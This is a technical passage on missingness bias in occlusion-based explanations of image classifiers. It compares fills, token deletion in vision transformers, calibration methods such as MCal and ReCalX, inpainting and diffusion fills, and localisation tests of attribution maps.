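Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. Missingness bias is a systematic shift in a model's predictions caused by how missing pixels are represented. The model's errors then depend on the "missing" regions instead of what is still visible.

The researchers compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-S, a small vision transformer. The models are similar in size (26 and 22 million parameters), and both were trained with the same basic augmentation, random crops and flips. The researchers divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them, painting the tiles black for ResNet-50 and deleting them from the input for ViT-S.

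With half the tiles black, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The transformer's predictions were still spread roughly evenly over the classes. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed tiles starting with the least salient, which are mostly background.

They also used WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning, to measure how closely each new label was related to the one it replaced. By the time a quarter of the picture was black, ResNet-50's new labels were largely irrelevant to the photograph. When the transformer changed its label, it tended to pick a related one.

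Tiles filled with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per picture or a random colour for every pixel gave similar results to black tiles. Blurring the tiles reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and a blurred tile still reveals some of what it should hide.

The bias was weaker for very large tiles, perhaps partly because they add much less edge than isolated small tiles hiding the same area. A square tile of side k has 4k pixels of edge and hides k² pixels, which gives 4/k pixels of edge per hidden pixel. That is 0.25 for a 16-pixel tile and 0.07 for a 56-pixel tile. I haven't seen anyone test this explanation directly.

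Deleting tiles accounts for only some of the transformer's advantage. When Jain and colleagues painted its tiles black instead, it did worse than with deletion but still much better than ResNet-50. The type of network therefore matters a lot. Training may matter too. Networks trained with augmentations such as CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another, may be less affected by patches, but the researchers left such augmentations out.

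The bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the maps agreed hardly more than random ones, so changing the fill from blue to green would give a mostly different explanation of the same prediction.

A sliding patch should disturb the classifier less than this, because it covers only a small part of the picture at a time. For an ordinary occlusion map, the 0.09 outside the object's box is a better guide to the size of the problem than the results with half the picture black.

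### Deleting tiles instead of painting them

A vision transformer makes deletion possible because of how it reads a picture:

1. It cuts the picture into tiles and turns each one into a token, which is a list of numbers.
2. It adds a code for the tile's position to each token.
3. It passes the tokens through attention layers, in which every token gathers information from the others.

The attention layers accept any number of tokens, so one can delete the hidden region's tokens after step 2 and process the remaining tokens as usual. These keep their position codes, which still encode where each tile was in the original image.

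In an attention layer, each token takes a weighted average of information from all the tokens, with weights aᵢ that add up to one. If we delete token k, the other weights in the first layer become

aᵢ / (1 − aₖ)

If the deleted token had a weight of 0.2, each remaining weight grows by a factor of 1.25. A black tile instead stays in the list, receives a share of the weight and adds its black content to the average.

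Deletion also avoids the problem of the black patch on the killer whale, because it uses no fill that could match the pixels underneath.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, make a kind of occlusion map this way. They delete one token at a time and record the drop in the probability of the correct class:

Δₖ = s(x) − s(x without token k)

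A picture with 196 tokens takes 196 runs, plus one for the full picture. The average drop for tokens outside the object's box is then divided by the average drop for tokens inside it. A ratio above 1 suggests that the network relies more on the surroundings than on the object.

This works only if the network accepts a variable number of tokens. ResNet-50 doesn't, because its filters slide over a complete grid. Transformers such as Swin also need a complete grid, because they merge blocks of neighbouring tiles between layers. The method also requires changing how the network runs, which rules out a classifier behind a web service.

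The hidden region should also line up with the tiles. Jain and colleagues delete every token that the region touches, even slightly. A 45-pixel square touches three or four tiles in each direction, depending on its position, so it removes between 9 and 16 tokens. Those tokens cover between 2,304 and 4,096 pixels, while the square itself covers 2,025. Some positions would then show larger drops just because they hide more. A 48-pixel square that moves in steps of 16 avoids this.

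Deleting tokens may not remove the bias completely. A transformer trained only on complete pictures has always received all 196 tokens, so an input with some missing also differs from its training data. I therefore think Kang and colleagues go too far when they write that the altered input stays within the model's natural input space and that the drop isolates the effect of removing information.

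There is good indirect evidence that deleting tokens does little to disturb a transformer on ImageNet. Jain and colleagues trained a second transformer with half of its tokens deleted at random, and deleting tokens changed its predictions about as often as it changed the ordinary transformer's. If missing tokens had badly disturbed the ordinary transformer, the second one's predictions should have changed less often. A result on medical images, described below, is less encouraging.

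### Weighting scores by familiarity

Another approach keeps the painted patch but tries to measure how strange the picture has become. Qiu and colleagues call their version OCCLUSION+. It works as follows:

1. Train a second network on the same training photographs to measure how closely a picture resembles the known classes. For each picture it produces a list of features, compares them with a stored direction for every class, and keeps the highest similarity, h.
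2. Compute h for the original picture, for an entirely gray picture and for each occluded picture.
3. Turn these into a familiarity score w, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

w = (h(occluded) − h(gray)) / (h(original) − h(gray))

4. Multiply the score under the patch by w before subtracting it, so that the drop s(x) − s(x′) becomes s(x) − w·s(x′).
5. Add up the results at every pixel that the patches covered.

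The original picture has a familiarity of 1 and the gray picture has 0. The method is meant to deal with overconfidence, since networks sometimes give confident answers to nonsense. Qiu and colleagues mention a handwritten-digit classifier that was 91% confident about a picture of pure noise. They argue that if a patch makes a picture strange, a high score for that picture deserves less trust.

That helps if the score under the patch is too high. For a patch that lowers the score by disturbing the network, it makes things worse, as one can see by rewriting the new drop:

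s(x) − w·s(x′) = [s(x) − s(x′)] + (1 − w)·s(x′)

The last term is never negative, so a less familiar picture always makes the region look more important. Suppose the original probability is 0.90 and a gray square on empty sky lowers it to 0.80, only because the square disturbs the classifier. The ordinary drop is 0.10. With a familiarity of 0.7, the OCCLUSION+ score is 0.90 − 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.34.

Multiplying the whole drop by w would give 0.07, which seems closer to what we want for the sky. But this could also hide a real drop, because the familiarity score depends on the object. If the patch covers the only dog in the picture, the remaining lawn may look natural but no longer closely resemble any class, so it can get the same low score as a strange picture.

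The results were mixed. The deletion test measures the area under the class probability curve, as in the MC-RISE comparison, so lower is better. The last two columns give the share of the map's brightness that lies inside the object's box, averaged over different cut-offs, so higher is better. Pascal VOC is a smaller collection of photographs with 20 classes.

| Pictures | Network | Deletion test, ordinary | Deletion test, OCCLUSION+ | Inside the box, ordinary | Inside the box, OCCLUSION+ |
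|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.179 | 0.152 | 0.812 | 0.811 |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.824 | 0.814 |
| Pascal VOC | ResNet-50 | 0.183 | 0.251 | 0.702 | 0.622 |
| Pascal VOC | VGG16 | 0.098 | 0.159 | 0.755 | 0.727 |

OCCLUSION+ did better on the deletion test in one case out of four and worse inside the box in all four, though the first of those four drops is tiny. Qiu and colleagues also report gains in all four cases on a modified deletion test. That test multiplies the probabilities by the same familiarity score that OCCLUSION+ uses, so it is partly biased in the method's favor.

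When 39 people were asked to choose between ordinary maps and OCCLUSION+ maps, they clearly preferred the OCCLUSION+ maps, which they found more complete, satisfying and trustworthy. But people can't see which parts of the image the classifier used, so they may simply prefer maps that cover the object neatly. The method also takes a lot of computation. Training the second network for ImageNet took 144 hours on four graphics cards.

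### Recalibrating the outputs

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) presents MCal, a method that corrects the network's logits without changing the picture or the network. In one of the paper's examples, a brain-scan classifier correctly outputs "tumor", then switches to "healthy" when masks cover irrelevant parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible.

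The correction has this form:

R(z) = Wz + b

Here z is the list of logits for a masked picture, W is a table of weights with one row and one column per class, and b is one number per class. To fit W and b, one does the following:

1. Run the classifier on a set of uncovered pictures and note its top class for each.
2. Mask random tiles in these pictures, run the classifier again and save the logits.
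3. Adjust W and b so that the corrected logits for each masked picture give as much probability as possible to the class from step 1.
4. Repeat this for different amounts of masking, from none of the tiles to 15/16 of them, and keep a separate W and b for each amount.
5. When making an explanation, use the W and b for the amount closest to that in the masked picture.

The fitting problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a false optimum. Each timed fitting run took at most five seconds.

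To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often each class comes out on top with and without masks. If pᵢ is the share of uncovered pictures assigned to class i and qᵢ is the share of masked ones, the measure is

Σ qᵢ · log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The bias is zero if masking leaves the share of images assigned to each class unchanged. If a classifier labels half of the uncovered scans "tumor" and half "healthy", but labels 80% of the masked scans "healthy", the bias is 0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

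They tested MCal with a vision transformer on brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope pictures of breast tissue. On one of these sets, the bias was 0.170 without correction and 0.0088 with MCal. Changing the transformer to ignore the masked tiles, as Jain and colleagues suggest, only reduced it to 0.150. Retraining the network did best on the brain scans, with a bias of 0.00067. MCal didn't harm accuracy, and on the brain scans the regions LIME ranked highest were better able to support the original answer on their own.

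The weak result for ignoring tiles is the discouraging evidence mentioned earlier, but the measure can count reasonable answers as bias. If the masks hide the tumour, even an ideal classifier would call more of the masked scans healthy. But hidden tumours can't explain all of the shift towards "healthy", because Sridhar and colleagues found the same shift when they left the central tiles uncovered, where tumours are most likely to be.

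The same problem affects the fitting. MCal's target is always the network's prediction on the uncovered image, even when the masks hide the evidence for that prediction. A correction that succeeded completely would make the network predict "tumor" with the tumor covered, which is no use for an occlusion map. In practice, a single W and b can't restore information missing from the logits, so the correction probably succeeds only partly.

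MCal also assumes that a linear correction is enough, that the logits are available, and that there are plenty of images to fit the correction on. W and b contain 20 numbers for four classes but 1,001,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where the correction could easily overfit. Sridhar and colleagues suggest penalising large weights or keeping only the diagonal of W, so that each class's logit gets its own multiplier.

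For a sliding patch, though, the diagonal version does almost nothing to a logit map. The patch has the same size at every position, so every position gets the same W and b. If w is the multiplier for the chosen class, its corrected drop is

w · (original drop) + a constant

A positive w leaves the pattern unchanged. Only the full table can change it, by mixing in the changes to the other classes' logits. A probability map can change more because softmax isn't linear.

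MCal also has a practical problem with small patches. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a 29-pixel square patch covers 1.7% of the area, which is closer to no masking than to 1/16. MCal would therefore use the correction it fitted to uncovered pictures, as it would for any square patch smaller than 40 pixels. To use MCal for an occlusion map, one should fit W and b on pictures covered by the actual sliding patch. Sridhar and colleagues tested LIME and a Shapley-based method but not occlusion maps, so it is unclear how well this would work.

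Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) recalibrate the classifier in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*. Their method, ReCalX, divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, which depends on the level of masking. They choose each temperature so that the network's probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 80% should be correct. They report that this makes explanations more robust.

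Dividing by a positive number never changes which class ranks first, so ReCalX keeps the network's predictions. This is an advantage when the goal is to explain that network, but ReCalX can't correct a mistaken prediction of "maze"; it can only make it less confident. MCal can change the prediction, which may correct a mistake or introduce one.

### Training on masked pictures

If a patch disturbs the network because it has never seen one, one can add patches to its training images. Jain and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 on pictures with a random half of their tiles painted black. As black tiles were added, it kept its original answers much better than the ordinary ResNet-50 did. The researchers also tested LIME maps for both networks by covering the top-ranked regions. The maps for the network trained with black tiles did clearly better than random maps, while those for the ordinary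 one barely differed from random ones.

The objection to retraining with occluded images is that the resulting map explains a different model. Suppose a network recognises dogs only by their faces. If we retrain it with random tiles missing, the face will often be hidden, so the network has to learn ears, legs and tails too. Covering the face then causes a much smaller drop in the dog score. The new map may therefore be wrong about the original network even if it is accurate for the retrained one.

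Jain and colleagues raise the same objection to ROAR, a 2018 method that tests attribution maps by removing pixels and retraining the network, and note that its inventors had already listed this drawback. The objection applies less to MCal, which leaves the network itself unchanged, but MCal's corrected outputs still differ from the original classifier's.

The objection doesn't apply if the retrained network is the one people use. A team that expects to need occlusion maps could train with masks from the start, so there is only one network to explain. The training masks should have the same kind of fill and roughly the same sizes as the patches in the later maps, since training on small black tiles may not prepare a network for one large gray square.

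Retraining a copy is riskier when the classifier is already in use. If the two networks often disagree on uncovered pictures, the copy is a poor substitute for the original. But even if they agree on every picture, they could still be using different parts of the dog.

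## Fills that imitate missing content

A patch should disturb the classifier less if it is filled with something that could have been in the photograph. This approach changes only the fill, not the network. But the fill still has to remove what was originally there, and a natural-looking fill doesn't always do that.

### Noise and blur

A noise fill replaces each pixel under the patch with a random colour. This avoids chance matches with the covered pixels, but it adds the unnatural texture mentioned earlier, and the random values average out over a larger area. If every value from 0 to 255 is equally likely, the mean over a patch of 45 by 45 pixels usually lies within 2 levels of mid-gray. A network that uses only a region's overall brightness will respond to noise much as it does to a gray square, so neither fill can show whether the network uses the brightness of a gray elephant. The score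 also changes a little with each draw, so two maps of the same photograph differ unless they use the same noise or average over many draws.

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. In a Gaussian blur, the weights follow a bell curve with a width of σ pixels. A pattern of stripes that repeats every λ pixels then keeps this share of its contrast:

exp(−2π²σ²/λ²)

After a Gaussian blur with σ = 10 pixels, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep less than 1% of their contrast, while those that repeat every 50 pixels keep 45% and every 100 pixels, 82%. The blur therefore removes fur and lettering but leaves large shapes and colours mostly intact. Agarwal and Nguyen applied this blur to the entire area of 2,000 correctly classified photographs, and the network still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for guessing among 1,000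 classes.

A small drop under a blurred patch can mean that the network doesn't use the region, or that it uses the shapes and colours that survived the blur. Blurring also barely changes smooth regions such as a clear sky, so it has the same problem there as a black patch on black fur. A larger σ removes more detail, but it also mixes in colours from farther outside the patch.

### A thousand birds

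Agarwal and Nguyen measured how well different fills remove an object. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs of birds, used a segmentation network to outline each bird, and filled the outline in four ways. Inception V3 then classified the filled pictures. The last column gives the MS-SSIM between the filled picture and the original. MS-SSIM is a version of SSIM that compares two pictures at several scales.

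| Fill | Still classified correctly | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 1.000 |
| Blur | 26.4% | 0.941 |
| Gray | 13.3% | 0.731 |
| Inpainting | 8.9% | 0.707 |
| Noise | 4.4% | 0.692 |

Noise left the fewest birds recognisable, although a bird-shaped area of noise looks nothing like a photograph. Inpainting left the second fewest and looked far more natural. A more realistic fill can therefore be worse at removing the object.

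However, the percentages don't measure removal alone. Gray and noise leave the bird's silhouette, which may help the network identify it. Noise may also push the network towards unrelated labels, which lowers accuracy without removing anything more. The inpainted pictures still show the water or branches around the bird, which can be real clues to the species. The best possible result is therefore above zero, and 4.4% could even be too low.

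Blurred objects are three times as recognisable as inpainted ones, and grayed-out objects are one and a half times as recognisable, although the paper describes both as three times as recognisable.

### An average picture

The fill can also be a pixel-by-pixel average of many images, so that the patch shows roughly what usually appears at that location. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) used this fill in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, which studied networks that control simulated robot arms. They first tried a blurred patch, but some of the networks confused the blurred spot with the target, so they switched to an average of frames from their test runs. The new maps appeared by eye to have fewer artifacts.

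An average image works best as a fill when all the images have the same layout, as aligned brain scans do. Photographs in ImageNet have no common layout, so their average is an almost uniform blur, and a patch cut from it is close to the old gray square. Even with aligned scans, the average is smoother than any real scan, and the patch hides little where a scan already looks like the average.

### Averaging scores over plausible contents

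Averaging pictures is different from averaging scores. The average of a brown dog and a white dog is a beige smear, which the network may never have seen. One can instead paste in the brown dog, run the classifier, paste in the white dog, run it again, and average the two scores. In general, if r stands for the content of the patch and u for the uncovered rest of the picture, the average score is

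s̄(u) = Σ q(r) · s(r, u)

The sum runs over every content the patch could have, and q(r) is the probability of that content. The drop for the patch is s(x) − s̄(u). There are far too many possible contents to try them all, so in practice one draws n of them at random and takes the mean of their scores:

s̄(u) ≈ (1/n) · Σⱼ s(rⱼ, u)

The result depends on where the replacement contents come from. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) compares two methods. One ignores the surroundings and pastes in whatever another photograph shows at the same location. The other, conditional sampling, draws contents r that fit the surroundings u, so q(r) becomes q(r | u).

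An invented example shows how much the two can differ. A patch covers part of a zebra's flank, and the network's output depends only on the pixels there. The network gives "zebra" a probability of 0.9 if the patch contains stripes and 0.1 if it doesn't. Stripes appear at that spot in 1% of other photographs, but the chance rises to 95% when stripes surround it.

| Source of the contents | Average score | Drop |
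|---|---|---|
| Independent of the surroundings | 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Conditional on the surroundings | 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86 | 0.04 |

Both averages are correct, but they measure different things. The independent average measures how much the score depends on the patch containing stripes rather than something unrelated. The conditional average measures how much the score changes when a good guess based on the surroundings replaces the actual content. Independent contents also produce strange pictures, such as a square of sky in the middle of a zebra, so they disturb the classifier in much the same way as a coloured patch.

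Drawing only a few contents makes the estimate of the conditional drop imprecise. With 10 draws for the zebra, there is about a 60% chance that all 10 contain stripes, in which case the estimate would be exactly zero. Otherwise it would be at least 0.08.

### Sampling from the neighbourhood

Conditional averaging requires a model of which contents are likely, as Sarpong and Commey point out. Zintgraf and colleagues kept theirs simple by assuming that a pixel depends mostly on its close neighbours and that this dependence is the same everywhere in a photograph. Their procedure is:

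1. Choose a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and a window of 14 by 14 around it. The 96 pixels between the two borders stay visible.
2. Draw a content for the patch from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve for many pixels at once that describes how their values vary together.
3. Run the classifier, repeat for 10 draws, and average the probabilities of the chosen class.
4. Compare this average p̄ with the original probability p.
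5. Do this for every patch position and average the results at each pixel.

If μₚ and μᵥ are the usual values of the hidden and visible pixels, the drawn contents centre on

μₚ + Σₚᵥ Σᵥᵥ⁻¹ (v − μᵥ)

Here v contains the visible pixel values, Σₚᵥ is the covariance between hidden and visible pixels, and Σᵥᵥ is the covariance among the visible pixels. The fill is a weighted mix of the ring of visible pixels around the hole, plus some natural-looking variation. It can continue a colour or gradient across the hole, but it can't produce a missing feature such as an eye.

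For step 4 they use the weight of evidence:

log₂(p / (1 − p)) − log₂(p̄ / (1 − p̄))

This is a difference in log-odds, so, like the margin, it doesn't flatten out near certainty. In the zebra example, it is about 6.2 for independent contents and 0.6 for conditional ones.

In maps for "ostrich" and "saxophone", the conditional version concentrated more on the object, while the independent version gave too much weight to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. Zintgraf and colleagues judged this by eye, though their paper also shows conditional maps for 34 randomly chosen photographs. For aligned brain scans, they also let the distribution depend on position in the scan, which made the maps slightly easier to interpret.

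The method was slow, taking 20 minutes per photograph with AlexNet, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG, all networks from 2012 to 2014. A 10-pixel patch has 215 × 215 = 46,225 positions on a 224 by 224 pixel picture, so 10 draws at each position require 462,250 runs of the network. At 1,000 pictures a second, that would still take nearly eight minutes, but a stride of 5 pixels would cut this to about 20 seconds.

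Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, found a cheaper version. They fit a normal distribution to patches taken from around the hole and replace the network with its linear approximation at the original picture. In a linear model, the average score over many fills equals the score for the average fill, so the random draws cancel out and only their mean μ remains. The drop becomes

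Σ gᵢ · (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where gᵢ is the gradient of the score at pixel i and the sum runs over the patch. One forward and one backward pass supply the gradients for every patch position. For a video clip with 196 positions, the approximation reduced the time from 0.73 to 0.30 seconds, and the conditional fill improved most of their test scores.

The shortcut's fill is effectively a local average, so it loses the variety that made averaging over contents attractive. A region that matches its surroundings again gets a drop near zero. A linear approximation is also least reliable for large changes, and measuring large changes was the main reason to prefer occlusion to a gradient map.

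### Inpainting

A trained generator can do more than extend the surrounding colour into a hole. In their sliding-patch method, Agarwal and Nguyen replace the gray fill with the output of an inpainting network and change nothing else. At each position, the network receives the picture and the mask and returns a completed picture, which supplies the content of the patch. They used DeepFill-v1, a 2018 model that takes 0.2 seconds to process a picture of 512 by 512 pixels on a graphics card. At that speed, a map with 4,356 positions takes about 15 minutes.

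They use a single completion for each position, which sets n = 1 in the average. This is harmless if all plausible completions give about the same score. But if only half of them contain a ball, the drop in score depends on which one the generator happens to produce.

Inpainted patches changed the probability less than gray ones when they missed the object. Agarwal and Nguyen also tested whether inpainting makes the maps less sensitive to patch size. For 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and 1,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes, they made maps with patches 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide and compared all 10 pairs of sizes. They used three measures of similarity: SSIM, the correlation between edge directions in the two maps, and the Spearman correlation, which compares how the maps rank their pixels. Higher values mean that the maps change less with patch size.

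| Photographs | Fill | SSIM | Edge directions | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Gray | 0.698 | 0.604 | 0.404 |
| ImageNet | Inpainting | 0.781 | 0.691 | 0.317 |
| Places365 | Gray | 0.577 | 0.674 | 0.452 |
| Places365 | Inpainting | 0.720 | 0.755 | 0.332 |

Inpainting made the maps steadier on the first two measures and less steady on the third, Spearman correlation. The Spearman difference of 0.09 on ImageNet is much larger than chance would explain, because variation between photographs mostly averages out over 1,000 of them. Agarwal and Nguyen still call the Spearman results on par, citing that variation.

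The inpainted maps may have more values near zero. When most of a map is near zero, tiny fluctuations determine how its pixels rank, which lowers the Spearman correlation. Two nearly blank maps also look alike, which raises SSIM. Some of the extra stability could therefore come from patches that had hardly any effect at either size.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, had already combined an inpainter with a search for the important pixels. Their method, FIDO, gives each cell of a 56 by 56 grid its own probability of removal. It draws random masks from these probabilities, fills the holes, runs the classifier, and uses the gradient to adjust the probabilities. Their preferred version searches for the smallest part of the picture that keeps the class score high when the inpainter repaints everything else. The search took about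 a minute per photograph and, like other gradient searches, requires access to the network's internals.

Chang and colleagues tried six fills: the mean colour, blur, noise, the average of nearby visible pixels, and two generative networks. The first three left more artifacts in the maps. Artifacts were also worse when they searched for the smallest removal that would lower the score, especially with the mean colour. They suspect that this task is too easy, because there are many ways to make a picture look like one of the 999 other classes. A sliding patch is less prone to this problem because its shape isn't chosen to lower the score as much as possible.

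Generative fills can fail when only the important part of a picture is kept. Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird in 50 photographs and used DeepFill-v1 to fill in the background, which it filled with feathers and beaks. When they removed the bird instead, the results looked realistic. DeepFill-v1 had learned to fill holes from what surrounds them, and most of the area around a bird is usually background. A small patch in the middle of a large object is closer to the difficult case, because most of the nearby pixels belong to the object.

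### When the generator puts the feature back

The main objection to inpainting is that, if the patch is small, the generator may paint back what the patch was supposed to hide. The class score then drops only slightly, even if the network relies on that feature. In Agarwal and Nguyen's photograph of a freight car, mentioned in the previous section, the inpainter completes the car under the patch.

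An experiment by Chang and colleagues supports the objection. They removed random pixels from 1,000 photographs, filled the holes in six ways and measured the probability of the correct class. Fills from the two generative networks produced the highest probabilities. Chang and colleagues present this as a success because they assume that scattered holes shouldn't affect the classification. But a generator that can restore an object well enough for the classifier to recognise it can also restore an ear under a small patch.

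Agarwal and Nguyen found that LIME usually gave steadier maps with inpainted superpixels than with gray ones, but many photographs of birds and medium-sized objects were exceptions. In the examples they show, the class probability stayed high whichever superpixels the inpainter replaced, so LIME had little change in probability to attribute to any of them.

The bird test doesn't refute the objection, because its mask covered the whole bird and left the generator no bird to copy. A sliding patch usually leaves most of the bird visible.

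Defenders of conditional fills can reply that a small drop in the class score is correct. Zintgraf and colleagues state that a region counts as important only if it matters for the class *and* is hard to predict from its neighbours. On this view, the map measures what a region adds beyond its surroundings, and a patch of stripes in the middle of a zebra adds very little.

This describes the number correctly, but whether it is the right number to use depends on the purpose of the map. The odd network uses only one patch on the zebra's flank, while a sensible network uses the stripes all over the body. With conditional contents, both get a drop near zero at that patch. With independent contents, the odd network gets a drop of 0.79 and the sensible one a much smaller drop, because it can still use the other stripes. Someone looking for faults in a classifier needs to tell these two networks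 apart, which they can't do with the conditional map.

Fills that imitate missing content mostly err by understating a patch's importance. If a patch has no effect on the network's score, the drop is zero whichever fill is used. A clear drop therefore shows that the score depends on the difference between the original content and the fill, though a badly painted fill can also cause a drop. A drop near zero is much weaker evidence that the patch has no effect, because the fill may resemble the original content.

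Filling the patch with generated content also makes the map depend on the generator. Zintgraf and colleagues expect more sophisticated generators to reduce the importance of predictable pixels even further. A hot spot on a map made with a 2018 inpainter could therefore disappear with a newer one, even though the photograph and the classifier are the same. Chang and colleagues mention only the benefit when they write that their method will improve along with generative models. Better generators will make fewer artifacts, but they will also restore more of what the patch hides.

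Whether an inpainter restores a covered feature depends on how well the rest of the image predicts it. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies on a small metal marker in one corner. Nothing around the marker predicts it, so an inpainter will probably paint plain background and the map will show the full effect of removing the marker. If the classifier relies on a watermark that repeats across the whole picture, the inpainter may restore it every time, and the map would then show little effect.

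The difference D between the fill and the original content, introduced earlier for flat colours, is small where the generator has put back nearly the same pixels. At those places, one can enlarge the patch until it covers the whole feature and its immediate surroundings. If D is large and the score stays the same, but a gray patch at the same place lowers the score, the gray itself probably caused the drop.

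### Diffusion models and healthy tissue

Diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise in many small steps, now make much more convincing fills than DeepFill-v1. Inpainted pictures do not always remain in-distribution, that is, similar to the training data, although *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes them that way. Each part of a picture can look real while the arrangement is unlikely, for example when beaks appear all over a meadow.

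*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) prompts Stable Diffusion to paint the class that the classifier ranks second into the removed area. The method removes at most half of the image, because the model often just adds another object when the hole is larger. It removes pixels in 16-by-16 blocks because the model fills isolated pixels poorly, and it leaves out classes that the model can't draw well. Prompting for a different class prevents the model from restoring the original feature. But it also adds evidence for that class, so a drop in the original class's probability no longer shows how much the hidden content contributed.

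Medicine offers a neater solution, because there the opposite of a disease is usually healthy tissue. Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, trained a diffusion model only on microscope pictures of normal lymph node tissue. Since it has never seen a tumour, it shouldn't be able to paint one. To fill a hole, they use a procedure called RePaint:

1. Start with a picture of pure noise.
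2. Let the model remove a little of the noise.
3. Outside the hole, replace the result with the original picture plus the amount of noise that suits this step.
4. Add some noise again and repeat steps 2 and 3, so that the hole and its surroundings come to fit together.
5. Continue until no noise is left.

In the averaging formula, q(r | u) becomes q(r | u, healthy). The drop then shows how the score would change if this piece of tissue were normal. Afshar and colleagues report that their fills improved on the best existing one by nearly a factor of two on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity. They use the fills to test other explanation methods rather than to make occlusion maps. In these tests, they fill in the regions that a heatmap marks as important.

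Even a perfect fill of healthy tissue can lower the classifier's tumour score only slightly if the sliding patch is much smaller than the tumour, because much of the tumour remains visible around it. A small square of normal tissue inside a tumour may also never occur in a real sample. Replacing the whole tumour at once avoids both problems but requires knowing where the tumour is.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* proposes using a healthy version of the entire scan, called a counterfactual, as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. This baseline must have a close to neutral score for the disease, be medically plausible, and differ as little as possible from the original. It helps most when the disease consists of something missing. For example, low values in pressure recordings of the oesophagus can mean that normal muscle contractions are absent.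 A baseline of zeros nearly matches those values and so hides the disease.

The paper makes the counterfactual in two ways. The first uses a network called a variational autoencoder to compress the scan into a short list of numbers, adjusts those numbers until the classifier's disease score falls, and turns them back into an image. The second uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the scan and then removes it while steering the result toward the healthy class, without using the classifier. Both gave more faithful attributions than the standard baselines on three medical datasets.

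The same picture could supply the fill for a sliding patch, though the paper tests only Integrated Gradients. Wherever the healthy version is identical to the original, the patch would change nothing and the drop would be zero, as with a black patch on black fur. The paper treats the equivalent result for Integrated Gradients as an advantage, because a perfect counterfactual differs from the scan only in the diseased pixels that cause the prediction, so only those pixels can receive attribution.

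But suppose again that the classifier relies on a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray. Training a diffusion model only on images of healthy patients doesn't teach it to remove the marker, so the map would show nothing there. The variational autoencoder might remove it, because the classifier's score guides its changes. The classifier would then determine what counts as disease, a circularity that the diffusion version avoids.

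## How occlusion maps and fills are tested

Every value in an occlusion map is a measured drop in a class score, so the map itself can hardly be wrong, but the usual interpretation of it can be. That interpretation is that the network relies on the hot regions and ignores the cold ones. Checking it would require knowing what the network relies on, which nobody knows. Researchers choose the training pictures and the labels, but the training procedure sets the 26 million weights of a ResNet-50 without labeling what any of them detects.

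Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, call the automatic evaluation of explanations an unsolved problem because there are no true explanations to compare them with. People could mark the important parts of each photograph by hand, but they would mark the parts they use to recognise a dog, which may not be the parts the classifier uses.

Comparing attribution methods with one another doesn't show which explanation is correct. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which explanation is correct before choosing a definition of importance. Researchers therefore test whether a map can do something a good map should, such as locate the object or predict which pixels the network's output depends on.

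### Object localisation

ImageNet comes with hand-drawn boxes around the objects in many photographs. The localisation test compares the map with such a box:

1. Keep only the pixels whose value in the map exceeds a cut-off, which is a fraction of the map's maximum.
2. Draw a box around them.
3. Divide the area that this box shares with the hand-drawn one by the area that the two cover together. The result is the intersection over union, or IoU.
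4. Count the photograph as an error if the IoU is below 0.5.

Agarwal and Nguyen ran this test on maps for ResNet-50, using a 29-pixel patch with a stride of 3. For each method, they tried 20 cut-offs on 1,000 separate photographs and kept the best one. The error was 41.9% for the gray patch and 38.95% for the inpainted one. A box around the whole picture, which requires no map, had an error of 39.7% in their table but 38.56% in its caption. The gray patch did worse than both figures. The inpainted patch beat only the first, by 0.75 percentage points, and chance can easily change the error by about one point with 2,000 photographs.

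The whole-picture box does well because ImageNet objects are large. Its IoU is the share of the picture that the object's box fills, so an error of about 40% means the object's box fills at least half the picture in about 60% of the photographs.

LIME did much better on this test, with errors of 28.05% for gray superpixels and 26.55% for inpainted ones. Superpixels follow visible edges, which helps a map match the object's box regardless of which parts of the image the network uses.

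A correct map can fail this test. If a network recognises cows from the surrounding meadow, the map should highlight the meadow, which counts as an error. A correct map can fail even if the network uses only the object. Suppose a dog's box measures 120 by 100 pixels and the network uses only the face, which measures 50 by 50. A perfect map then has an IoU of 2,500/12,000, or 0.21, and fails.

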